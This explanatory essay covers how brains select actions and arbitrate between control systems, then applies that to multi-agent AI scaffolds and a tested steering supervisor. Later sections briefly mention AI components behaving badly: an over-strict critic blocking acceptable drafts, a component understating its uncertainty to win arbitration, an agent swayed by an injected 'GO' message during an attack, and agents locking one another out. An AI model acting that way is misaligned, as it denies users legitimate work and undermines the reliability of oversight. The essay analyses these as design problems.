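Suppose the rat's feeding system becomes active. It sends a command towards the muscles and a signal to the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia. Striatal neurons in the feeding channel then inhibit that channel's output neurons through a connection called the direct pathway. The output neurons had been inhibiting the feeding command, so silencing them releases it.

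Meanwhile, the active systems also excite the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output neurons in every channel. In the feeding channel, inhibition from the striatum outweighs this excitation. In the other channels it doesn't, so the output neurons suppress the rival actions more strongly than before.

As a simplified example of how the two effects combine, suppose each channel has a resting output of 0.2, and three actions have saliences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The striatum subtracts each action's salience from its own channel, and the subthalamic nucleus adds half the total salience, 0.6, to each. The outputs become 0, 0.5 and 0.7, so only the first action can go ahead.

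If all three actions had a salience of 0.8, the subthalamic nucleus would add 1.2 and every output would rise to 0.6, so the rat would do nothing. In the 2001 model, another structure, the globus pallidus, reduces this problem. The more the subthalamic nucleus excites it, the more it inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. This feedback keeps the outputs in a workable range as the number of competing actions grows.

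The same circuit can interrupt an action. If a shadow passes overhead while the rat is eating, the new signal excites the subthalamic nucleus, which raises the output in all channels. This global pause stops the feeding, and the slower, more focused signal from the striatum then releases escape. Once an action has begun, a loop through the thalamus and cortex strengthens its input, so the action persists.

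Drug experiments support parts of this account. When researchers silence the output neurons that control orienting movements, a rat seems unable to resist turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if it can. The rat can still coordinate its head and mouth, but it has lost control over whether to make the movement. Rats also keep basic behaviours such as eating, grooming and defence after losing most of the forebrain, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia severely disrupts these behaviours.

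### Robots with a model of the basal ganglia

A circuit that selects the right signal in a simulation might still fail to control a body with noisy sensors. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, therefore put the model in a small wheeled robot with a gripper. The robot had five behaviours, including looking for a cylinder, picking it up and following a wall. The cylinders represented food, and the robot had to carry them to a lit "nest" in the corner of a 55-centimetre arena.

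In five trials of five minutes each, the robot made about 10,000 selections. In 84.4% of these, one behaviour was fully released and all the others were blocked. The winning behaviour was only partly released in 9.7%, and no behaviour won in 5.9%. The current behaviour continued in 10.1% of cases even though another had a higher salience, which is evidence of the persistence the theory requires.

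The researchers then added 0.4 to the salience of every behaviour. The differences between the behaviours stayed the same, so a rule that always chose the highest salience would have made the same choices. But the robot kept alternating between looking for a cylinder and trying to pick it up, and it never completed the foraging sequence in five two-minute trials. Prescott and colleagues compare this to the disorganized behaviour of animals in conflict situations. The result also suggests that the circuit works well only within a certain range of salience.

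In *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003) compared a basal ganglia model with a simple winner-takes-all rule. Their Lego robot had to "ingest" energy on dark tiles and "digest" it on bright ones. It started with enough energy for less than nine minutes, but all 9 runs with the basal ganglia model and all 10 with the simple rule lasted more than an hour.

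The model's advantage was in how the robot used its time. With the model, the robot's median bout of ingesting lasted about 80% longer than under the simple rule, and its store of undigested energy was almost full 25% of the time, compared with less than 13%. In a second experiment, where the robot could also groom, the simple rule made it switch back and forth between grooming and ingesting, while the model could be tuned to avoid this.

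However, only the basal ganglia model had a feedback signal that made the current action persist. The comparison shows that persistence is useful, but other designs could provide it too. Girard and colleagues acknowledge that a feedback loop could be added to the simple rule, although they think it would then need another control mechanism. Both teams also set the salience formulas by hand, so their robot experiments tested whether the circuit can choose between saliences, but not how a brain calculates them.

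### Measuring conflict

When two actions are almost equally attractive, a brain may benefit from gathering more evidence or paying closer attention, but it first has to detect that the choice is difficult. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain does this by measuring conflict, meaning the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses.

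For two responses that inhibit each other with a strength of 1, the measure is the product of their activations:

conflict = *a*₁ × *a*₂

If both activations are 0.5, conflict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, although the total activation is the same. If only one response is active, conflict is zero. With more than two responses, the measure adds the products for all pairs, so three responses at 0.5 give 0.75. Conflict therefore increases when the responses are stronger, more numerous or more evenly matched.

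The classic example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word and name the colour of its ink. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink, because reading is automatic and activates the wrong answer. Botvinick and colleagues took an existing computer model of the task and added a unit that measured conflict, without changing anything else. Conflict was highest when the word didn't match the ink colour. In brain-imaging studies, the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is also most active in this condition.

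The theory may also explain an electrical signal that appears when people make mistakes in fast tasks. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the correct response becomes active just as the person is making the wrong one, which creates a brief conflict. In one experiment where participants had to wait two seconds before responding, the signal did not appear after errors. The competition between the responses would probably have ended before they responded.

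In a second set of simulations, high conflict on one Stroop trial increased control on later trials by strengthening the influence of the instruction to name the ink. If this shifts the activations from 0.5 each to 0.9 for the ink and 0.1 for the word, conflict falls from 0.25 to 0.09, reducing the need for extra control. This loop could explain why mismatched words interfere less when they are common. It also works without an inner supervisor to decide when to increase control.

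Kerns, Cohen and colleagues found in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control* that conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate predicted later adjustments in brain activity and behaviour. The theory predicts this, but a correlation can't establish that the cingulate activity caused the adjustments.

A clearer weakness of the original model, by Botvinick and colleagues, is that it adjusts control for the task as a whole rather than for individual words. People show less interference from words that usually appear in the wrong colour, even when those words are mixed with others that usually appear in the right one. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, showed that the model therefore can't reproduce this effect.

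### Patients who hurry difficult choices

Conflict could also trigger or prolong the global pause, giving the brain more time to make a difficult choice. Evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who receive deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers electrical pulses to the subthalamic nucleus. The treatment greatly improves their movement but can make them impulsive.

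*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the stimulation interferes with the pause. Participants learned how often each of several symbols was correct, then chose between new pairs of them. The choice was easy when one symbol had been correct 80% of the time and the other 30%, but hard when the rates were 80% and 70%. People normally slow down for the hard choices, but patients with the stimulation on sped up.

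Medication, by contrast, made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes but did not change how conflict affected their speed. This makes it less likely that the hurried choices were a general result of having Parkinson's disease or being treated for it.

A follow-up study by Frank's group, led by James Cavanagh, concluded that several brain areas work together to allow more time for difficult decisions (Brown University, 2011). The study recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Stronger activity over the middle of the frontal lobe normally went with more cautious responses to hard choices, but stimulation reversed this relationship. The result links the conflict signal to the subthalamic pause.

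Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus doesn't simply switch it off. In Humphries and Gurney's model, stimulation can both excite and inhibit neurons in the output nuclei. So although the patient studies are good evidence that the subthalamic nucleus affects the timing of difficult choices, they don't show exactly how. They also don't establish that the basal ganglia make the choice, because a pause would be just as useful if the actions competed elsewhere in the brain.

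### Competition within the cortex

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek argues that possible actions compete largely in the brain areas that guide movement. In his affordance competition hypothesis, published in 2007, the brain prepares several available actions at once. An affordance is an opportunity for action, such as a cup within reach. The areas of cortex that specify how to reach for the cup also help decide whether to do so, and the basal ganglia are one of several influences on the decision.

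Cisek and John Kalaska found evidence for this in monkeys in 2005. They showed each monkey two possible targets to reach for, and only later gave a cue indicating which was correct. Before the cue, groups of neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, represented both reaches at the same time. After the cue, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other faded.

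This is strong evidence against the idea that the brain chooses a goal before it starts planning a movement. It is weaker evidence against a central switch, because in the model of Redgrave and colleagues the cortex also prepares several actions at once. The two accounts differ on where the competition between actions ends. If it ends in the basal ganglia, activity there should indicate the selected action before the cortex commits to it.

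David Thura and Cisek tested this in a 2017 study. Monkeys watched tokens move one by one to either of two targets and reached for the target they guessed would end up with more. Activity in the motor areas of the cortex followed the changing evidence. Neurons in the globus pallidus, including its output section, did not indicate the direction of the reach until after the cortex had committed to a choice, but the activity of many of them changed as the urgency to decide grew.

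That is a serious problem for the claim that the basal ganglia select every movement. But both options were reaches with the same arm, and Redgrave and colleagues had already suggested that the motor part of the basal ganglia may select which body part to use and leave the exact movement to other circuits. A choice between reaching with the arm and looking away would better test their suggestion.

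### Choice or vigour

Another view is that the basal ganglia mainly set the vigour of a movement, meaning its speed and size. Robert Turner and Michel Desmurget defended a version of this view in 2010. When they temporarily inactivated part of the basal ganglia's output in monkeys, the animals made slower and smaller movements but could still perform learned sequences in the right order. If this output were needed to select each step, the monkeys should have made more mistakes in the order.

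Slow movement alone doesn't distinguish the two views. In the robot built by Prescott and colleagues, a partly released action also moved the wheels more slowly, because the signal that selected an action also scaled its strength. The intact order of the sequences is harder to explain with the selection theory. Other circuits may have taken over the well-practised sequences, in which case the basal ganglia might still be important for new choices.

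More recent work suggests that vigour is only part of the explanation. In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex of mice as the animals accumulated evidence for a decision. The researchers inhibited either the direct pathway or the indirect pathway, a second route through the basal ganglia traditionally thought to suppress movement.

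In the classic account, the direct pathway activates the cortex and the indirect pathway inhibits it, so the two manipulations should have had opposite effects on overall cortical activity. Instead, they pushed the pattern of activity in opposite directions along the decision axis, which separates the patterns associated with one choice from those associated with the other. It is not obvious why a system that controlled only vigour would do this. But the study examined a part of the striatum involved in cognition, and the result might not apply to the circuits that control reaching.

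### Two pathways active at once

The classic account also treats the direct and indirect pathways as "go" and "stop" signals. In 2013, Guohong Cui and colleagues used an optical fibre to measure activity in each pathway in the brains of mice. Both pathways became active when the mice began an action and were quieter when they were still. If the indirect pathway were only a stop signal, it should have been quiet when a movement began.

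One explanation is that the direct pathway releases the chosen action while the indirect pathway suppresses its rivals. This explanation fits the selection theory better than a simple contest between "go" and "stop" does. But the optical fibre measured the combined activity of many neurons, so it could not show whether the active indirect-pathway neurons were the ones that suppress the rival actions.

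The relationship between the pathways may also change during an action. According to *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* (2025), earlier experiments found that both pathways are active at the start of a sequence, but their activity becomes largely separate while the animal performs it. Different groups of neurons within each pathway respond when the animal starts or stops the sequence, carries out a single step, or switches from one part to the next. *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, a 2025 review, concludes that the go-and-stop model has survived many challenges, but with important corrections.

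Selecting an action doesn't seem to require completely separate direct and indirect pathways. In monkeys, the two overlap heavily. Girard, Lienard and colleagues built a simulation with this overlap, based on anatomical data and on the activity of neurons at rest, and it could still select actions (*A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, 2020).

The timing of the two pathways may affect how long a decision takes. *How the dynamic interplay of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways shapes the time course* (2026) describes a network model that reached a decision quickly when the direct pathway became dominant in one channel, and took longer when the indirect pathway became active first. A single circuit could therefore influence both which action is selected and how urgently the animal commits to it, so evidence that the basal ganglia control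 urgency does not rule out a role in choice.

Recordings from monkeys also suggest that the basal ganglia do more than carry out decisions made elsewhere. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) reports that signals in the ventral striatum first reflected an option's value and then developed into signals about the choice. The experiment could not show whether the later signals represented the chosen option or the movement needed to obtain it. To separate these, researchers could vary the movement each option requires, so that a monkey sometimes looks left and sometimes right to choose the same reward.

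## How the brain decides which control system to follow

To choose between actions, a brain needs to estimate how good each one is. It seems to have at least two ways of doing this, and they can disagree even though both serve the same animal. So besides selecting an action, which may be the job of the basal ganglia, the brain has to decide which estimate to trust.

Planning, or model-based control, works out the consequences of an action. A rat may know that pressing a lever releases a food pellet and that the pellet drops into a tray, and it can combine these facts to conclude that the lever is worth pressing. Model-free control instead stores a single number for each action, called a cached value, which summarizes how much reward has followed that action. The number is quick to look up but doesn't record what the reward was.

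Researchers can tell the two systems apart by changing the reward after training. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then made the food less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing it with illness, and tested the rats without delivering any food. A rat that plans should press less straight away, while one that relies on cached values should carry on as before because nothing has changed the stored number.

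After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, but after long training on a single lever they press about as often as they did before the devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to the devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each system can evidently control behaviour when the other is not working.

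When a rat keeps working for food it no longer wants, the problem is closer to a coordination failure than a goal conflict. Daw, Niv and Dayan argue that the brain's two control systems pursue "identical rational ends", and *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (2020) agrees that they differ only in their algorithms. The rat's brain has the information that the food is now bad, but in Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 model, the cached value of the lever changes only after the rat has pressed it and received the bad food.

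### The two-step task

Devaluation tests an animal once, whereas the two-step task (unrelated to the two-step test for goal conflict) lets researchers look for both kinds of control on every trial. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave the task to 17 people for 201 trials each. On each trial, a person first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered another pair of options, whose chances of paying out money changed slowly during the experiment.

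Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route, and wins. A model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner should do the opposite, because B is the usual route to the blue screen. If both screens seemed to offer a 50% chance of winning before this trial, and the estimate for blue now rises to 60%, the two choices are worth

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

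B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The participants' choices showed signs of both methods. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the route had been common or rare, as planning predicts. In a statistical model that mixed the two, planning had a median weight of 39% and model-free learning 61%. Participants varied a lot, and only 7 of the 17 showed both effects in the expected direction.

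Brain scans from the same experiment complicated the idea of two separate systems. Researchers had linked the ventral striatum to model-free prediction errors, the differences between the reward a person gets and the reward the cached value predicts. Activity there also reflected planning, and more so in people whose choices relied more on it. This makes it hard to picture arbitration as a simple switch between two brain regions.

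### Following the less uncertain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that, for each action, the brain uses whichever system's value estimate is less uncertain. Uncertainty here means the variance of the values that remain plausible given the animal's experience, which is different from risk. A lever that delivers a reward half the time is risky, but an animal that has learned the exact odds isn't uncertain about its value.

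Suppose planning puts the value of an action at 6 with a variance of 4, while the cached value is 3 with a variance of 1. The rule picks the cached value, so the action counts as worth 3. A softer version weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

(0.25 × 6 + 1 × 3) / (0.25 + 1) = 3.6

The two versions can lead to different choices. If another action is worth 3.3, an animal that follows the more certain estimate will prefer that action, while one that uses the precision-weighted average will prefer this one. The weighted average also makes better use of the evidence because, if the two systems make independent errors, its variance is 0.8, lower than either system's alone. The 2005 model uses the simpler version, though the paper mentions the weighted average as an alternative. Under both versions, predicting a larger reward does not give a system more influence.

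The rule can also explain why control shifts with training. Planning uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about the food immediately affects the estimated value of every action that leads to it. Cached values update one step at a time, working back from the food, so they are less certain early in training. But planning requires calculation, which in the model adds noise at every step. After long training, this noise makes the planned estimate of the value of pressing the lever less certain than the cached one.

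Two exceptions fit the same explanation. Even after long training, rats enter the food tray less often once the food has been devalued. Entering the tray is only one step from the reward, so planning it adds little noise. Rats that learn about two actions and two foods also stay sensitive to devaluation, because they have less experience with each one and planning makes better use of limited data. The evidence about the food tray is weaker, since the difference was significant only when the experimenters combined several groups of rats.

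The noise in planning is an assumption, and the model is meant to reproduce the pattern of results rather than exact response rates. Kool et al. (2018) review a related approach in which the brain weighs the benefits of planning against its costs. They also describe ways the systems can cooperate. For example, the brain could plan a few steps ahead and use a cached value for everything beyond that point, a possibility the 2005 paper also mentions.

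### An arbitrator in the prefrontal cortex

If the arbitrator calculated every variance exactly, it could use up the computation that cached values save. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, tested a method that needs less computation, in which the brain judges each system by how wrong its recent predictions have been.

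Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes the experiment, in which people in a brain scanner moved through a series of on-screen rooms, turning left or right at two points, and collected the coins in the last room. Before each round, they learned which colours of coin they could exchange for money. They had to plan a route to the right room when only some colours counted, but habit was more useful when every colour did. The researchers also changed the probability of getting from one room to another, which made planning more or less reliable.

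The cached-value system makes an error when a reward is unexpected, and the planning system makes an error when a choice leads to an unexpected room. If the planning system predicts a 90% chance of reaching a room, arriving there produces an error of 0.1, while arriving in a room with a predicted chance of 10% produces an error of 0.9. A run of large errors lowers a system's reliability and therefore its share of control.

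This model explained the participants' choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Activity in two areas near the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked both the reliability of each system and the comparison between them. The connection between these areas and the posterior putamen, which is involved in habits, also changed according to which system was more reliable, but the researchers found no such change in connections with the planning areas. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default and that the arbitrator brings in planning by inhibiting the habit system. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, again found that prefrontal activity was negatively linked to activity in the putamen when planning dominated.

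The balance depends on task complexity as well as reliability. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) tested 24 people, 22 of them in a scanner, on a similar task. They varied how predictable the moves were (90% to 10%, or 50% to 50%) and whether the second stage offered two options or four. People planned more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected them to give up planning. They fell back on cached values only when the task was both complex and unpredictable. In a Caltech thesis, Ding found that three types of prediction error guide arbitration, so the comparison may draw on more signals than the original model assumed.

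Scans can't show whether these areas cause the shift in control. In *Neurostimulation reveals context-dependent arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Weissengruber, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this by passing a weak electric current through the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier work had linked to reliability. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted the balance between planning and cached values in opposite directions. Stimulation also changed how often people switched between the two systems. Both effects depended on whether the task favoured planning at the time, as one would expect if the current affected an arbitrator rather than one of the two systems.

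Experiments on a neighbouring region have had mixed results. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) reduced planning by disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation. The group then tried to increase planning by applying a current to the same place in 22 people, but found no effect (Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues, 2014, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*). They estimated that the study had at least a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, so it could easily have missed one. It also stimulated a different region from the one Weissengruber's team chose, so it doesn't contradict their result.

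### Doubts about the two systems

In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that researchers had misread data from the two-step task. They gave people much more detailed instructions, and one version explained the task through a story about magic carpets that the wind sometimes blows off course. With these instructions, people mostly planned, and their choices showed little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They also simulated agents that only planned but misunderstood the task, and the standard analysis wrongly classified these agents as using a mixture of both systems. Many real participants also misunderstood the task in important ways.

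If that is right, a weight of 39% for planning could come from people who always plan but use various wrong models, rather than from a balance between two systems. Kim and Park's coin task doesn't resolve this, because its direct behavioural check rules out only a purely model-free strategy, and the doubt is whether people use a model-free system. The experiments on rats are less vulnerable to this objection because they don't depend on the same analysis, and damage to different brain areas has opposite effects on sensitivity to devaluation.

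Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig raised a different objection in 2019. They accept that habits exist but doubt that habits depend on values. In their model, an action grows stronger each time the animal performs it, whether or not a reward follows. Suppose a habit's strength starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1 with each repetition. It reaches 0.65 after 10 repetitions and 0.88 after 20. Devaluing the food doesn't change the habit's strength, so a well-trained rat keeps pressing the lever. The model also explains why people in repeated-choice tasks tend to stick with an option regardless of reward, as participants did in the 2011 study by Daw and colleagues.

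This would be a serious problem for the rule of following the less uncertain value, because a habit would have no value to be uncertain about. The arbitrator would have to compare planning's estimate of reward with habit's tendency to repeat an action, which are different kinds of quantity.

### Modules with separate needs

The competing systems described so far have had the same goal. Zack Dulberg and colleagues tested whether an agent can benefit from having parts with different goals. In their 2023 paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, simulated agents had to move around a grid and find the right resources to keep several bodily needs near their ideal levels.

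One design was a single learner whose reward combined all the needs. The other was a set of modules that each learned from only one need. Each module estimated the value of every possible move for its need, and the agent added up these estimates and made the move with the highest total.

Suppose moving left is worth 5 for food and 2 for water, while moving right is worth 1 for food and 4 for water. The totals are 7 and 5, so the agent goes left. Once the agent has eaten, the food module's values might be 2 for left and 1 for right. The totals become 4 and 5, so the agent goes right.

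The modular agents kept their needs satisfied better than the single learner did. They also coped better when the environment changed, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more needs. They explored without being instructed to, whereas the single learner relied on random moves that the designers had to build in. When the agent goes to a new part of the grid because it is hungry, the water module learns about that area too, although it would not have sent the agent there. Dulberg and colleagues also attribute part of the benefit to simpler learning, since each module has to represent only what matters to its own need.

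The result is good evidence that an agent can benefit from internal conflict, but the conflict in these simulations was easy to manage. Every need belonged to the same agent, and all the modules gave their estimates in units the agent could add. No module could block another or misreport its values. If the food module had used numbers ten times as large, it would have determined the agent's choice almost every time.

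A composite agent with a single assigned goal is most like this when parts of that goal compete. For example, a user may want an accurate report produced quickly and cheaply, and separate components could estimate how each possible next step would affect accuracy, speed and cost. The over-strict critic can reject a draft outright instead of having its concern weighed against the others, so it isn't a useful module in this sense.

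### What composite agents could borrow

Arbitration in the 2005 model works because both systems estimate the same quantity, the expected reward from an action. In a composite agent, a searcher may return a summary, a critic a verdict and a budget monitor a warning, and the scaffold has no obvious way to weigh these against each other. A designer could ask the critic for the probability that the draft is right, then let the scaffold apply the threshold that suits the user. An over-strict critic then could not block a draft that meets the user's threshold.

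This works only if the critic reports the probabilities it actually estimates. A designer can encourage that by penalizing the critic by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct draft as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a draft has a 0.9 chance of being correct, reporting 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25.

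The systems' uncertainty estimates need to be equally accurate. If the planning system in the earlier example reported a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, the precision-weighted value would rise from 3.6 to 5.4, and the winner-takes-all value would double from 3 to 6. An overconfident component can dominate a team's decisions in the same way. The method tested by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty offers some protection because it estimates each system's reliability from its past errors, not its reported certainty.

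But building such a record requires feedback. Participants in the coin task found out after every round where they had ended up and what they had earned. A team that writes a report on bus lanes may never find out whether the cost it reported was right. Track records should be more useful for code and mathematical proofs, which a program can check.

A composite agent could also pause, as the brain does, when two actions compete closely. If one searcher reports a cost of 7 million and another reports 12 million, the scaffold can hold back the writer and order another search. Waiting usually does less harm here than it would to a rat with a hawk overhead. But this method responds only to disagreement. If two copies of a model both miss the second phase of the bus lanes, they will agree on 7 million and the scaffold will let the writer proceed.

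Animals also benefit from a physical limit that designers have to build into software. A rat's feeding and drinking systems share one mouth, but software agents can all write to the same server at once. In Anthropic's migration experiment, a scaffold that let only one component change the backend would have stopped the agents from locking one another out, though it would not have settled which language to use. Some teams add a steering agent to guide the others, but it can't enforce a decision if the rest can act without it.

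### Where the comparison breaks down

The control systems in a brain share one body. If a rat starves, its planning system and its habits both stop, so neither can gain for long at the other's expense. In an AI agent system, a search agent's run ends when it returns its summary, whether or not the final report is any good, and its training may have rewarded something other than the user's goal. The rule of following the less uncertain estimate assumes that both systems estimate the same thing. It can settle a disagreement about facts, but a component that benefits when its estimate is followed could exploit the rule by understating its uncertainty. A designer can imitate the effect of a shared body by giving every component credit for the whole result, but this could make a component that reviews the others' work too lenient.

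A brain also can't make eight copies of its planning system. A scaffold can, and this can distort the arbitration. Suppose eight copies of a model each return the estimate of 6 with a variance of 4, based on the same documents. If the scaffold treats them as independent, their combined precision is 2, and the weighted value becomes

(2 × 6 + 1 × 3) / (2 + 1) = 5

The value has risen from 3.6 to 5 even though the team has no new evidence. The scaffold should count estimates from the same source as roughly one, but it may be hard to tell how much two agents' errors overlap.

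In the model of the coin task, the arbitrator receives prediction errors, which contain no arguments. An orchestrator that is a language model, however, reads what the other agents write, and confident or persistent messages may sway it, as the "GO" message swayed an agent during the attack on Hugging Face. A scaffold can reduce this risk by calculating reliability from checked results rather than the agents' arguments.

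But language also lets agents correct one another in ways that brain systems apparently can't. A planner can tell a worker that the user no longer needs a figure, and the worker can stop looking for it at once. The rat's planning system can't update the lever's cached value this directly. Composite agents should therefore be able to repair some coordination failures much faster than a brain can.

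For multi-component AI agents, a person weighing advice may be a closer comparison than a brain weighing habit against planning. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, people balanced what others told them against their own experience. Part of the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was active as they did so, and it overlapped with the area that Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had identified. *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* proposes that the brain compares many kinds of "expert" system by their reliability. The overlap fits that proposal, although one brain area can take part in different calculations.

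### A comparison with gene networks

The most detailed attempt to base agent design on biology, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), uses cells instead of brains. It compares AI agents to gene regulatory networks, in which the products of some genes switch others on or off. A gene and an agent's capability each receive signals, produce an output, and have a stored state that affects how they respond. Banu uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with structure, to show that the two have the same form of interface.

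That is correct but uninformative, because a vending machine has the same form. It takes in coins and button presses, tracks the money inserted, and produces a drink. A shared interface is no reason to expect a design that works in cells to work for agents. Banu does not claim that the two kinds of system work by the same mechanisms or fail in the same ways, and reports cases in which the biological design did no better than a naive baseline.

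Some of the resulting designs are sensible, but the reasons for using them don't come from biology. According to one theorem, an agent will eventually stop if it has a fixed budget it can't add to and every real step uses some minimum amount. With 1,000 tokens and at least 50 per step, it can take at most 20 steps. This follows from simple division, and engineers already set such limits.

Another design comes from the coherent feed-forward loop, a circuit that lets a cell ignore brief signals. In one form of the circuit, a gene switches on only when two signals are both present. Banu compares this to requiring a second, independent approval before an agent acts. If a writer agent makes an error in 10% of its reports and a critic agent misses 20% of those errors, 2% of reports contain an error that gets past the critic. If the critic is a copy of the writer and misses 90% of the errors, the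 figure rises to 9%. Banu's error bound accounts for correlated errors like these, but a designer would still have to measure the correlation in the actual team.

The program that accompanies the theory also includes a watcher, which stops a run after too many retries and requests for help, similar to a pause under conflict. Banu supports the watcher with an earlier study of planning tasks, in which failed runs averaged 9.4 routing decisions and successful runs 7.3. But difficult tasks could cause both the extra decisions and the failures, so the difference doesn't show that stopping a run early would help.

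The evidence for the theory as a whole is also limited. Banu proves four theorems about how teams behave as they grow and finds that the theorems agree qualitatively with published benchmarks, but matching known results is easier than predicting new ones. The program passes 1,813 software tests, which are evidence that it runs as designed, but not that teams using it do better work.

A stronger test of any design borrowed from biology would compare it with simple alternatives on the same tasks and budget. To test the reliability rule, researchers could build three teams of agents from the same models and give them the same documents. One team would weight its members by their past accuracy, another would give them equal votes, and a third would let one fixed member decide. If the weighted team did no better than the others on new tasks, the evidence from the brain would not justify using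 the rule.

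## Tests of methods for keeping agent teams on one goal

Many agent systems try to stay on the assigned goal by planning at the start and checking at the end. Neither step helps much during the run, when a search agent may spend its whole budget on a side issue. Shen and colleagues, who described the over-strict critic as a case of goal drift, tested a supervisor that monitors the run and intervenes while the result can still change.

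### A steering agent

The steering agent is a language model whose input contains the user's goal and the record of the run so far. After each step, it either lets the run continue or intervenes. When it supervises a single search agent, it intervenes by writing a note of one to three sentences, which may give the exact query to run next. The search agent sees the note for only one action.

Writing a note takes about 30 seconds, so the steering agent first makes a cheap judgement, in about 0.3 seconds, of whether the next action is likely to matter. It doesn't write anything at this stage. The scaffold just compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no". If "yes" is four times as likely as "no", the step has a priority *v* of 0.8. The operator sets a threshold *τ*, and the odds of an intervention are

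*v*/(1 − *v*) ÷ *τ*/(1 − *τ*)

With a threshold of 0.5, a step with priority 0.8 triggers a note 80% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts this to 31%, so an operator can reduce interventions without retraining the model.

Shen and colleagues trained the steering agent by comparing runs with and without its notes. They took a point in an earlier run, tried four notes there, and let the search agent continue twice after each note and twice with no note. Suppose the runs without a note score 0.5 on average, and the runs with the four notes average 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The average of all five figures is 0.54, so training makes the steering agent more likely to write notes like the first two and less likely to write notes like the last two. They trained the low-compute judgement to rank such points by how much the notes change the score on average, in either direction, which here is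 (0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25.

This is similar to Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward, which also compares a result with what would have happened otherwise. Rerunning from a saved point provides the alternative result, but each training question can require up to 60 continuations. The method also needs questions with known answers and actions that agents can repeat safely, which rules out sending an email, for example.

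The low-compute judgement learns where a note changes the result, but not whether the change is good. If a run would score 0.8 without help and the four notes lead to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every note does harm, yet that point in the run gets a high priority of 0.375. The first note also counts as a success in training, because 0.7 is above the overall average of 0.5. This weakness should matter less as the notes improve.

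The main test used seven sets of factual questions and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. Without supervision, the search agent scored 42.7 and took 6.4 turns per question. Shen and colleagues also trained the same supervising model, in the same way, to write a plan in advance or to check the answer at the end, and used it in those roles.

| Supervision | Change in score, untrained | Change in score, trained | Turns per question, trained |
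|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| Check at the end | −1.1 | +2.2 | 6.8 |
| Steering during the run | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.2 |

The trained steering agent gained 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 points before training, and averaged 0.93 notes per question. It also raised the scores of three other search models by 5.9 to 15.8 points without further training.

The comparison between the three kinds of supervision is fair, but the gain over no supervision is harder to interpret. The supervisor, Qwen3-8B, was a stronger model than the search agent, Qwen2.5-7B, so some of the gain may have come from a better model choosing the queries. The gain rose to 17.11 points when the supervisor intervened as often as possible, which fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B answering the questions alone after similar training would be a useful extra baseline.

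### Steering a team of five

Shen and colleagues then added the steering agent to a team with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. Here it saw only the messages the agents sent one another. It could deliver a message unchanged, attach guidance for the recipient, or send it back to its author for revision.

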